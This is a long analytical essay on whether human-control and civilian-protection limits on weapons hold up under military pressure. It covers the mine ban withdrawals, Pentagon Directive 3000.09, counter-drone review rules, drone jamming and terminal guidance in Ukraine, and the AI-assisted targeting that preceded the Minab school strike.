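Between 27 June and 20 August 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the mine ban treaty. The three Baltic states completed their withdrawal that December, and Finland and Poland were to follow in early 2026, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). All five countries border Russia, and all gave its full-scale invasion of Ukraine as their reason for leaving.

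None of them was at war. The treaty does not let a country withdraw during an armed conflict, so a government that fears an invasion has reason to leave early. Ukraine, which was already fighting, announced in July 2025 that it would "suspend" the treaty instead. The other members said the treaty does not allow suspension. Ukraine has continued to make and use antipersonnel mines, including some delivered by drone.

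Poland plans to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines, and production could begin by the end of 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. That is about a quarter of the more than 55 million that treaty members have destroyed. Many of the civilians at risk would be Poles, so the "third parties" in these cases include a country's own people, who have no part in the military's decisions but live beside the minefields.

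Most members have stayed in the Mine Ban Treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts 162, including three that joined recently. Norway, which also borders Russia, has not left. But most of the 162 have no powerful enemy on their border, so their membership is weak evidence of what they would do if they had one.

### When delay counts as a risk

In the United States, unauthorised drones over military bases have put pressure on a different kind of limit, the reviews that a weapon must pass before troops can use it. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that jam, seize or shoot down drones. Officials who approve them must now treat delay as an operational risk, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. The Pentagon's announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, includes these changes:

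- The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
- Officials should grant interim approval when tests support a low or manageable risk.
- If an official does not act within 30 days, the unit that asked must notify Hegseth's office.

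Much of this is sensible, because delay can leave a base undefended and a second review of an identical system may find nothing new. But the memo also changes the risks for the reviewer, and a cautious official may well find it easier to approve a request than to reject it. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force in charge of counter-drone work. The article mentions no such duty for someone who approves a weapon that later causes an accident.

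A lot also depends on what counts as a "material change". A jammer that is harmless in a desert could disrupt an airliner's navigation near a city, and a software update could change which objects a system identifies as hostile. The most important checks will survive if reviewers treat such changes as material. Otherwise, an approval for one version may cover a weapon that behaves quite differently.

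Hegseth's corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance is dated 5 November and tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The corrections described in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) are about which lawyers handle the reviews, and they do not change the limit on repeated safety reviews.

The Pentagon says the original memo does not authorise anyone to compromise the safety of the public or of service members. A separate agreement of 9 November gives that claim some support. Five departments, including Defense, agreed to work with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civilian regulator of American airspace, which will assess whether new counter-drone systems endanger aircraft. The departments did not publish the agreement. In a press release quoted in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized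 drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026), they promise that the FAA will review systems "quickly" and can restrict airspace if it sees a danger. The FAA could therefore respond to a dangerous weapon by keeping airliners out of the area while the weapon stays in use.

### Whose safety lasts?

These cases suggest that limits last longer when they protect the user's own troops and plans than when they protect third parties. During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army took its Patriots out of automatic readiness soon after one of them had killed a friendly aircrew. By contrast, the Pentagon dropped the 1% limit on cluster munitions when no war required it to. In 2020 it cited the safety of American troops as a reason to relax limits that protected civilians. If military AI follows this pattern, a command that recalls a drone would outlast a rule that makes the drone wait while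 someone checks for civilians.

The 30-day limit on American mines is a counterexample, since the Pentagon justifies it mainly as a protection for civilians. Part of the explanation may be that American forces also benefit from minefields that clear themselves, because they usually fight abroad and expect to advance. The 2020 statement gave the aim as denying terrain "temporarily". A country that expects to defend the same border for years has less use for a mine that expires in a month.

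Cost explains the difference at least as well as who benefits does. By 2020 every mine in the Pentagon's operational inventory already had safety features, so the Pentagon could keep the rule without buying anything. The 1% limit would have made it replace or give up a large stock of shells. The racing argument predicts both outcomes regardless of who benefits. To separate the two explanations, we would need an expensive safeguard that survives although it protects only outsiders, or a cheap one that disappears although it protects the user.

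A safety limit may not survive even when it protects the user's own troops. Unexploded submunitions also endanger soldiers who advance over the same ground. Former senator Patrick Leahy warned that Hegseth's mine policy would kill American troops as well as civilians. The Pentagon judged that its forces would gain more from the extra firepower than they would lose.

Third parties keep their protection more easily when somebody with power represents them. Airline passengers can vote, and the FAA can close airspace to protect them. Farmers in a foreign country have no such regulator and no vote, but treaties can give them weaker representation. According to Mines Action Canada, no member of the 2008 cluster munition convention is confirmed to have used, produced or transferred the weapons since joining. Lithuania is the only country to have left. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major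 Findings Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that Lithuania's defence minister suggested in August 2023 that the country leave so that it could "acquire and use" cluster munitions, and that the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Like the mine ban, the convention has held best among countries that do not expect to be invaded.

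## What do the rules on human control of weapons require, and are they holding?

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon order that binds only the department. Scharre led the group that drafted it in 2012, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. A later defence secretary could replace it without asking Congress or another government.

US policy allows the armed forces to develop and use lethal autonomous weapons under certain conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The primer contradicts some news reports that have described the directive as a ban.

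### Who picked the target?

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) classifies a weapon by who selects its targets. A person can select a particular formation as a target, but naming a type of vehicle does not count as selecting. If an officer sends an armed drone to attack a tank formation she has chosen, the drone is semi-autonomous, even if it finds the tanks itself, decides which to attack first and times its own shots. If she tells it to attack any tank of a certain model, the drone is autonomous. Scharre (2023), in the line-by-line commentary *NOTEWORTHY*, considers this distinction the revision's most significant clarification, because the old wording had caused a lot of confusion about how much a weapon could do before it counted as autonomous.

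The directive does not cover cyberweapons, unarmed drones or mines, although a mine certainly attacks without further intervention by an operator.

### Judgment before launch

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains in another briefing that a person must assess the conditions and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without a human in the loop, so the rule doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

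The officer in the example exercises her judgement when she studies the valley, checks whether villagers are using the road and launches the drone. If villagers arrive ten minutes later, the standard alone does not require anyone to be able to call the drone back.

The directive does not define "appropriate". Leaving it open may be reasonable, since a ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to respond and a team planning a raid may have days. But such a vague word gives an official little basis for rejecting a weapon. According to Scharre, American diplomats have built their position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons around the same phrase. Campaigners want the stricter standard of "meaningful human control", and UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban.

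### Tests, signatures and exceptions

The directive's more specific clauses do more to keep the officer in control. The weapon must be tested in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. It must finish its attack within the time and area the officer intended or, if it can't, break off or ask for further instructions. Operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. After any software change, testers must check that the critical safety features still work. Nearly all these requirements help the commander, so armed forces can be expected to accept them if the control argument is right.

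Three senior officials must usually approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

Many weapons are exempt from this senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need it, and neither do supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. A gun that automatically shoots down drones over a base can therefore be exempt if an operator supervises it. The main checks on such a gun are the ordinary safety and legal reviews. In his September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons, Hegseth told officials to speed up those reviews.

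The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole, but the waiver applies only to the senior review and its conditions. The armed services would still have to test the weapon and have lawyers examine it under other parts of the directive.

### Had any weapon needed the review?

In 2019, seven years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said it had not yet required a senior review of any weapon. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no programme had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or the Deputy Secretary had waived the review for those that had.

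Scharre's commentary suggests another reason, which is that the system barely worked. The old directive did not tell the services where to send a request, and nothing in the buying process made them check whether a weapon needed one. The 2023 version names an office for requests, requires officials to document any claim that a weapon is exempt, and sets up a working group to advise them.

Whether the directive worked depends on which explanation is right. If designers avoided autonomous weapons because they did not want to face review by three senior officials, the directive restrained them. If nobody wanted to build such weapons, it did not change what the armed forces did. If people did not know how to apply, some weapons may have escaped a review they should have had. The spokesperson's statement is consistent with all three explanations, and it does not cover the years since 2019, when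 interest in autonomous drones has grown enormously.

There is better evidence about how closely Pentagon teams follow a related set of guidelines. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's tenets for responsible AI, and that three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

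Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, distinguished the 2021 memo containing the tenets from a binding instruction. But the directive requires a monitoring plan before the Pentagon fields any weapon that needs senior review, so a "don't know" from one of those programmes would be worrying. In 2023, the office that teaches staff about the tenets had permission to hire 10 people. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and the GAO thought the rest would probably stay empty.

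### What loosened in 2023

Compared with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the 2023 directive is looser in some places and tighter in others:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim of testing | "Ensure" that weapons work as expected | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do | Looser |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and area | Tighter |
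| Changes to an approved weapon | No explicit rule | New senior review if the change is substantial | Tighter |
| Supervised defensive weapons with no people on site | Senior review | Exempt | Looser |
| Danger to people and objects that are not targets | No explicit check | Senior officials must consider it | Tighter |
| Request for a waiver | Three officials together | Any one of four officials | Looser |

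The change to the rule on defensive weapons affects human control the most. Under the old rule, a weapon exempt from senior review had people beside it who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Now the Pentagon can put a supervised autonomous weapon on an uncrewed ship without that review, and the operator may be far away. Scharre notes that the exemption for weapons defending uncrewed vehicles, unlike the one for crewed ships, is not limited to sudden or massed attacks.

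The 2023 text also dropped a 2012 rule that barred semi-autonomous weapons on drones from starting to choose their own targets if they lost contact with the operator. This change matters less than it seems to, because a drone that can choose its own targets has an autonomous mode, and most weapons with an autonomous mode need senior review under the 2023 text. Designers therefore needed senior approval for such a drone before 2023 and still do.

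The burden each safeguard places on armed forces explains this pattern fairly well. A limit on the area of an attack is easy to adopt and helps the commander, and it was added. Keeping a person next to every defensive weapon is expensive and defeats much of the purpose of an uncrewed ship, so the Pentagon stopped requiring it. This fits the racing argument, which implies that armed forces will keep the safeguards that burden them little and drop the ones that burden them heavily.

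However, Pentagon officials did not cite a rival as the reason for the changes. Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's policy on emerging capabilities, described them as minor refinements and attributed their timing to the "timelines of DoD bureaucracy", since the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Breaking Defense also quotes him as saying that the directive prohibits no particular weapon. The department's announcement added only a vague reference to "changes in the world". The Arms Control Association, a Washington group, suspected that the aim was to get autonomous weapons into service sooner by making the review easier to follow. Both accounts could be true, because a clearer process helps developers whether they are being careful or rushing.

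### When AI acts first

American planners cited rivals much more openly in 2026. In April, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack. The Pentagon did not publish the document, which is unclassified, but Bloomberg described it in a June report that NDTV carried.

The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning a person starts each action. A new chapter on the future describes systems in which AI would start the action and a person would monitor it. According to the chapter, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

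Monitoring gives a person much less control if they have no time to object. If software starts 20 attacks a minute, a person monitoring all of them has three seconds for each. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute and still made the wrong decision. According to the doctrine itself, AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it.

The doctrine also warns the armed forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. An appendix cautions that automation cannot replace human thinking. The new edition also says more about preventing civilian harm. It came out weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children.

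The chapter on the future is a forecast and does not repeal any clause of Directive 3000.09. The Joint Staff says the revision took several years and drew on exercises and wargames, so fear of a rival may have been only one of several influences. Still, the phrase "may require" reflects the racing argument, because the planners expect that other countries' choices could force the United States to give up human control.

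A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. If that is true, American forces currently keep more control than the directive requires. But they could abandon the practice without violating the directive, because it does not require a human in the loop.

### Ninety days to rewrite the directive

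On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. On 24 July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treated the update as pending and argued for tighter definitions.

A yearly review would suit a technology that changes this quickly, since testing standards written for the image classifiers of 2012 are of little use for software that plans an attack. But officials who want to drop a safeguard will also have a chance to do so every year, instead of every ten years.

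The most important question for the new version may be what counts as a weapon. A program might compare radar and satellite data, choose a target and send its coordinates to a missile. If the missile flies only to those coordinates, officials might class it as an ordinary guided weapon and the program as a planning aid. Neither would then go through senior review, even though no person had chosen the target.

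*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the directive should cover any software that can select and engage targets without a person, whether it runs inside a drone or at headquarters. This seems right. The directive's definition already depends on who picks the target, so there is little reason to cover only the machine that carries the explosive.

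CSIS wants American forces to start experimenting with autonomy immediately in training and exercises, because Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine" and learning from every engagement. But the same paper says that nobody has fielded a drone that is truly autonomous from start to finish, and that Russia's V2U has come closest. The case for urgency is weaker if the V2U still falls short. The recommendation is sensible either way, because it is much safer to discover in an exercise than in a war that a drone ignores its orders.

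### What the Senate committee would put into law

A law would be harder to loosen than a directive, because Congress would have to change it. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027. The draft would write the directive's phrase about human judgement and its review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require the armed forces to:

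- let operators supervise autonomous systems and intervene or stop them;
- build in fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target;
- report failures, unintended behaviour and near misses to a central repository.

The Senate text's requirement that operators be able to intervene could have a large effect. Under the directive, a weapon can qualify as autonomous whether or not anyone can override it. A major military reason for wanting autonomous weapons is that they can keep working when an enemy jams their radio link, but an operator who has lost the link cannot stop the weapon. A strict reading of the Senate text might therefore rule out some of the weapons that the armed forces want most, though a looser one might let a timer that ends the attack count as a fail-safe.

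The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. Two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced most of the language, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Senators from both parties evidently believed that the United States could expand its use of autonomous weapons and still insist on being able to stop them.

The committee also wanted to prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A bipartisan group in Congress had sought such a ban in 2023. A president gives up very little by accepting it, since few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war for them. According to Hoffman, even the Soviet planners behind Perimeter rejected a fully automatic system. Support for the ban is therefore not evidence for either the racing argument or the control argument.

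Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a stricter ban in a separate bill, which would also keep AI out of nuclear targeting, but the committee left it out. Under the committee's text, a president would still have to order a launch, but AI could help choose the targets. A ban on AI launch decisions also would not help much if a president acted on a false warning from AI.

The full Senate and the House of Representatives still had to agree on a text before the committee's draft could become law. The draft included a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. After the Army issued its own plans for autonomous units on 1 October, National Law Review noted that this provision was only in the Senate's version and might be dropped.

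### A command with a stake in autonomy

According to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026), Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Quantico marine base on 30 September 2026, without waiting for Congress. It would become the military's 12th combatant command. A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from all the services, usually for one region or one kind of task.

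A team called Project Agincourt is setting up the command. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, issued a memo on 30 November that called for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon planned to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. She writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. According to National Law Review, however, the president can create the command himself and notify Congress within 60 days, but the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may require a law. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress did not act, Hegseth could delegate the powers he already has.

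The command would leave the requirements of Directive 3000.09 unchanged, but it would shift influence inside the Pentagon, because a four-star officer would have a career interest in getting autonomous systems into service quickly. The memo gives the command the mission of building cheap uncrewed systems fast and in large numbers, and of "winning the cost exchange" with the enemy. The mission statement does not mention human judgement, but it is too short for the omission to prove much.

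Spending is better evidence of whether the rules are holding. The Pentagon set up a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million, then requested about $54 billion for it in fiscal 2027, roughly 240 times as much, according to CSIS. In the same year's budget request, the Pentagon proposed a two-thirds cut in funding for its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that sets testing standards under Directive 3000.09. The Senate draft would make that office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected. Congress could reject the cut, but the proposal suggests that the Pentagon does not expect to enforce its testing rules strictly.

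The Senate's version of the command would also have authority to run operational tests. Operators who use a weapon every day may be good at finding its faults, and Ding's history of the Patriot shows what can happen when nobody listens to them. But the command would then both promote autonomous weapons and judge whether they were ready. Much of the pressure for nuclear safety devices, by contrast, came from people outside the armed forces.

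The new command's definition of success will therefore matter at least as much as the directive's wording. In a letter of 19 October, West and Strasiser promised that competitions, exercises and "combat performance" would decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity and which it cuts, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. If the judges count only how many targets a drone destroys for its price, they will favour one that never waits for permission. Companies will have a commercial reason to build drones that obey orders if the judges also penalise those that ignore a recall order or attack friendly troops.

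## Does combat reward autonomy over control?

The planners of the Autonomous Warfare Command want combat performance to help decide which systems the Pentagon buys. The war in Ukraine already shows that combat can cut off a pilot's control of a drone. Both armies attack with first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that carry explosives and send live video to a pilot, who steers them into their targets. Both also jam each other's radio links. Some engineers have responded with software that finishes the attack if the pilot loses contact. Others have replaced the radio with a fibre-optic cable so that the pilot stays in contact until impact.

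### How a jammer cuts off the pilot

An FPV drone's radio link carries the pilot's commands one way and video the other. A jammer drowns out the link by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance they travel, so if the jammer and the pilot's transmitter are equally powerful, the noise at the drone is stronger than the commands by a factor of

(distance to the pilot ÷ distance to the jammer)².

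Suppose a drone is flying towards a truck that carries a jammer, 11 km from the pilot. Halfway there, the drone receives noise and commands at equal strength. When it is 1 km from the truck, the noise is 100 times stronger than the commands, and at 100 metres it is about 12,000 times stronger. Hills, better aerials and changes of frequency all affect these numbers, but the pilot tends to lose contact near the end of the flight, just when she has to aim the drone. She may lose contact even without a jammer if the drone dives behind trees or a ridge.

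An army that insisted on radio control until impact would therefore miss many targets, as the earlier comparison of two invented weapons assumed.

### Software for the last stretch

With terminal guidance, the pilot still flies the drone towards the target and marks it on her screen. Software then finds the same object in each new video frame and steers to keep it in the centre. If jamming cuts the link, the drone keeps flying towards the target. According to the website Trench Art, terminal guidance was first used at scale on short-range FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range "middle strike" drones in 2026.

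Most of the performance figures probably come from the companies that sell the software. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, has a module, costing about $50, that is supposed to make strikes up to four times as successful as those under a pilot's control. A fourfold improvement is impossible for pilots who already hit more than a quarter of their targets, so the figure must describe poor conditions. Swift Beat, a company linked to the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, has a quadcopter with a claimed direct-hit rate of over 70%. Both figures are hard to interpret without details of the targets and how heavy the jamming was.

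Even a much smaller improvement would be worth buying. Suppose a $500 drone hits 20% of the time, so each hit costs $2,500. A $50 module that doubled the hit rate would cut the cost per hit to $1,375 ($550 ÷ 0.4). The module would more than pay for itself if it raised the hit rate above 22%.

The software had serious limits, at least at first. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, evidently from 2025, reported that the drones could not yet hit moving trucks.

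Ukraine now also uses AI guidance at much longer range. A defence source told the military publisher Janes that Ukrainian forces had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones against targets inside Russia in the three months to September 2026. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* that the Hornet has a range of over 200 km and an optical system for "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". This description does not make clear whether a person normally approves each target. If nobody does, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

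### A cable in place of the radio

A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin cable as it flies, which carries the pilot's commands and the drone's video. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes such drones as effectively unjammable, with a very clear picture and a range of over 30 km. It says they helped make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region unsustainable before Ukrainian forces withdrew in March 2025. Some of its evidence comes from Russian war bloggers' videos, which are likely to overrepresent successful attacks.

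Russia began using fibre-optic drones on a large scale in 2024 and took Ukraine by surprise. In January 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that the two armies used about the same number of drones but that Ukraine was only "catching up" on fibre-optic ones, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). He may have had reason to stress a shortage if he wanted more equipment.

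Ukraine's defence ministry, which has reason to stress its successes, reported that the armed forces received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through its procurement agency in 2025. By April 2026 it had delivered at least 344,000 more, over 92% of the 2025 total, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total* (2026). Those deliveries took under four months, so the monthly rate rose from about 31,000 to more than 86,000. The ministry also admitted that sharply rising component prices had put contracts at risk.

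StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) claims that 32% of Ukrainian drones used fibre-optic cable by late April, compared with 24% of Russian ones. This fits poorly with Syrskyi's statement three months earlier. Ukraine could have overtaken Russia during its spring deliveries, but StrategyPage gives no source for its percentages, so Syrskyi's statement is the better evidence.

### Why did the cable spread first?

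Armies adopted the cable on a large scale about a year before they adopted terminal guidance on FPV drones. The reported numbers for the cable are also larger, although the two are hard to compare. NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian company, has reportedly delivered over 50,000 guidance modules, but it is only one supplier, and pilots may not use the software on every flight.

The cable probably spread first because it was technically simpler than autonomy. A pilot can follow a moving truck, notice that it is a decoy or choose another target, while developers had to train software to do even the first of these. But the cable and its spool take up weight that could otherwise go to explosives or a bigger battery, and the cable can break. It also can't reach a target 200 km away. The Hornet therefore shows what armies choose where a cable cannot reach, but not that they would give up a pilot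 they could keep.

This is good evidence against the simplest racing argument, that an army under pressure drops any control that burdens it. During the most intense war in Europe since 1945, Russia and Ukraine accepted shorter range and extra weight to keep a pilot steering. But they did so because a pilot with a working link hits more targets, and they have also bought software that acts without a pilot wherever that hits more.

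In October 2025 Scharre told Rodriguez that pilots still controlled most of the tens of thousands of drones on Ukraine's front lines, and that the drones did not cooperate in any real way. He expects this to change over several decades, as swarms of thousands of drones coordinate their own attacks and people change only their general instructions. A cable to each drone would not help the commander of such a swarm much, because even with perfect video she could not make decisions for thousands of drones at once. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Syrskyi's predecessor, expected autonomous weapons to transform the battlefield by 2027.

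### Autonomy, speed and loss of control

Combat can reward autonomy, which lets a weapon keep working without a person. It can also reward speed, because a target may escape or shoot first. No commander gains anything from being unable to direct or stop her own weapon, but uncontrollable weapons can still spread as a side effect of autonomy and speed.

How far autonomy reduces control depends largely on how long the software acts alone. A drone flying at 100 km/h that locks on from 500 metres away reaches its target in 18 seconds. By the summer of 2025, NORDA's software could reportedly lock on from 2,000 metres, a distance that takes 72 seconds at the same speed. Little is likely to change at the target in 18 seconds, but in 72 seconds a targeted truck could stop beside a bus full of civilians. A longer lock-on range is a military advantage because the drone can still hit its target if the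 pilot loses contact earlier, but it also lengthens the time in which the pilot may be unable to call off the attack.

An autonomous weapon can be quite predictable during a short final approach. The pilot has seen the target and knows roughly where the drone will hit. The software may shift its aim from the target to a similar shape beside it, but engineers can fly hundreds of test approaches and measure how often this happens. A drone's last 18 seconds are easier to predict than a hurried human decision, such as the Patriot operator's approval of the shot at the British Tornado.

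Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but not in close ground combat. Someone in an upstairs window may be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot. With terminal guidance, the pilot can judge which before she marks the target, but no pilot makes that judgement when a drone searches for its own targets.

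| System | Who chooses the target | Main limit on control |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic FPV drone | Pilot | The cable may break |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Pilot | She may be unable to stop the final approach |
| Drone that searches for its own targets | Software, in an area that people chose | It may be out of contact for most of the flight |
| Guided missile and an AI-assisted target list | Staff, with suggestions from software | They may have too little time to check |

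The last row needs no autonomous weapon at all.

### Who chose the targets in Iran?

Military staff already use AI to decide what to attack. Greatreporter's *U.S. School Massacre in Iran Raises Questions Over AI Warfare* (2026) traces the public debate about this to the war in Gaza, where investigative reporters revealed that Israeli intelligence used algorithmic systems for targeting. To judge how much control Israeli officers kept, we would also need to know how long they examined each target and how many they rejected.

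US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, in the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said the system identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

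Accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did inside Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported instead that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder's number is close to the total that the two countries hit that day, so the article may have credited Claude with the output of the whole process.

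### What happened at Minab

On the first morning, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Amnesty International's investigation, *USA/Iran*, concluded that guided weapons struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the compound next door, so the missiles apparently went where American staff had sent them.

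In October, Pentagon officials planned to hold the report on the strike until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. The public knows of them only through officials who took part in the investigation and spoke anonymously. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), these officials described an accumulation of small errors, beginning with the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault, which left little time to finalise the targets. They also said that intelligence about the site was out of date, that the Pentagon had cut staff who work to protect civilians, and that personnel relied too much on AI.

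According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, an analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Nobody from the civilian protection teams reviewed the site before the attack. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to catch outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software.

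*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an earlier account from March, blamed people alone. Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign said analysts had missed visible changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. The later account is probably better informed, because its sources worked on the investigation, but in both accounts the original mistake was human. No published evidence shows that an AI system chose the school on its own. The investigators reportedly criticised people for trusting software to do a check that it did not do.

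### How approval becomes empty

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Even if they did, that authority may have meant little. Staff once took hours to prepare a proposed target list and assess whether each target suited the operation, but officials familiar with the investigation said Maven had helped compress much of this work into minutes.

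Strikes on 1,000 targets in 24 hours work out at one every 86 seconds. This isn't the time that anyone spent on each target, because many people worked at once and had compiled much of the list years earlier. But the number of targets affects how many mistakes get through. Suppose software and staff propose N targets, a share e of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones. The number of wrongful strikes is then

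N × e × (1 − c).

The table uses invented numbers:

| Review | Targets | Share wrong | Share of errors caught | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 | 2% | 90% | 0.2 |
| Careful, with more reviewers | 1,000 | 2% | 90% | 2 |
| Hurried | 1,000 | 2% | 30% | 14 |
| Hurried, with better data | 1,000 | 1% | 30% | 7 |

In all four rows, a person approves every strike. With ten times as many targets and reviewers who have to hurry, there are 70 times as many wrongful strikes. If the data have half as many errors, there are still 35 times as many. Reviewers who catch no errors don't prevent any wrongful strikes, but they will still be responsible for the result.

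Lawfare makes a similar point about Minab, that AI lets one operator engage more targets, so the effects of bad data spread faster. Steven Feldstein, a former US official at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that staff have very little time to check that targets are legitimate. He predicts that this will lead to mistakes.

### Did the enemy set the pace?

In Ukraine, jamming leaves engineers little choice but to protect the link or do without it. The United States and Israel, by contrast, chose when to start their war, and the officials who described the investigation attributed the compressed schedule before Minab to the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault. A large first strike has real advantages, since leaders and missile launchers can move once the enemy knows that an attack has begun. But American staff could have spent longer checking a fixed building that had been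 on file for years.

Software that turns hours of work into minutes can also give people more time to check. NDTV reported in its article on the new targeting doctrine that several targeting experts hope more AI will prevent such mistakes, for example by comparing each target with public sites such as Google Maps and sending anything odd to a person. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the changes said the new functions had already found some anomalies. A commander who uses AI has to decide whether to use the time it saves for more checks or for more targets, but Minab gives no reason to think she must choose between AI and careful review.

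So far, the Pentagon has shown more interest in extending the use of Maven than in explaining what went wrong. By September more than 100,000 personnel were using it (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The US Army had reacted within days when a Patriot killed two British airmen, but the dead at Minab were foreign civilians. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries don't get AI tools with features to prevent such harm because they rarely ask for them.

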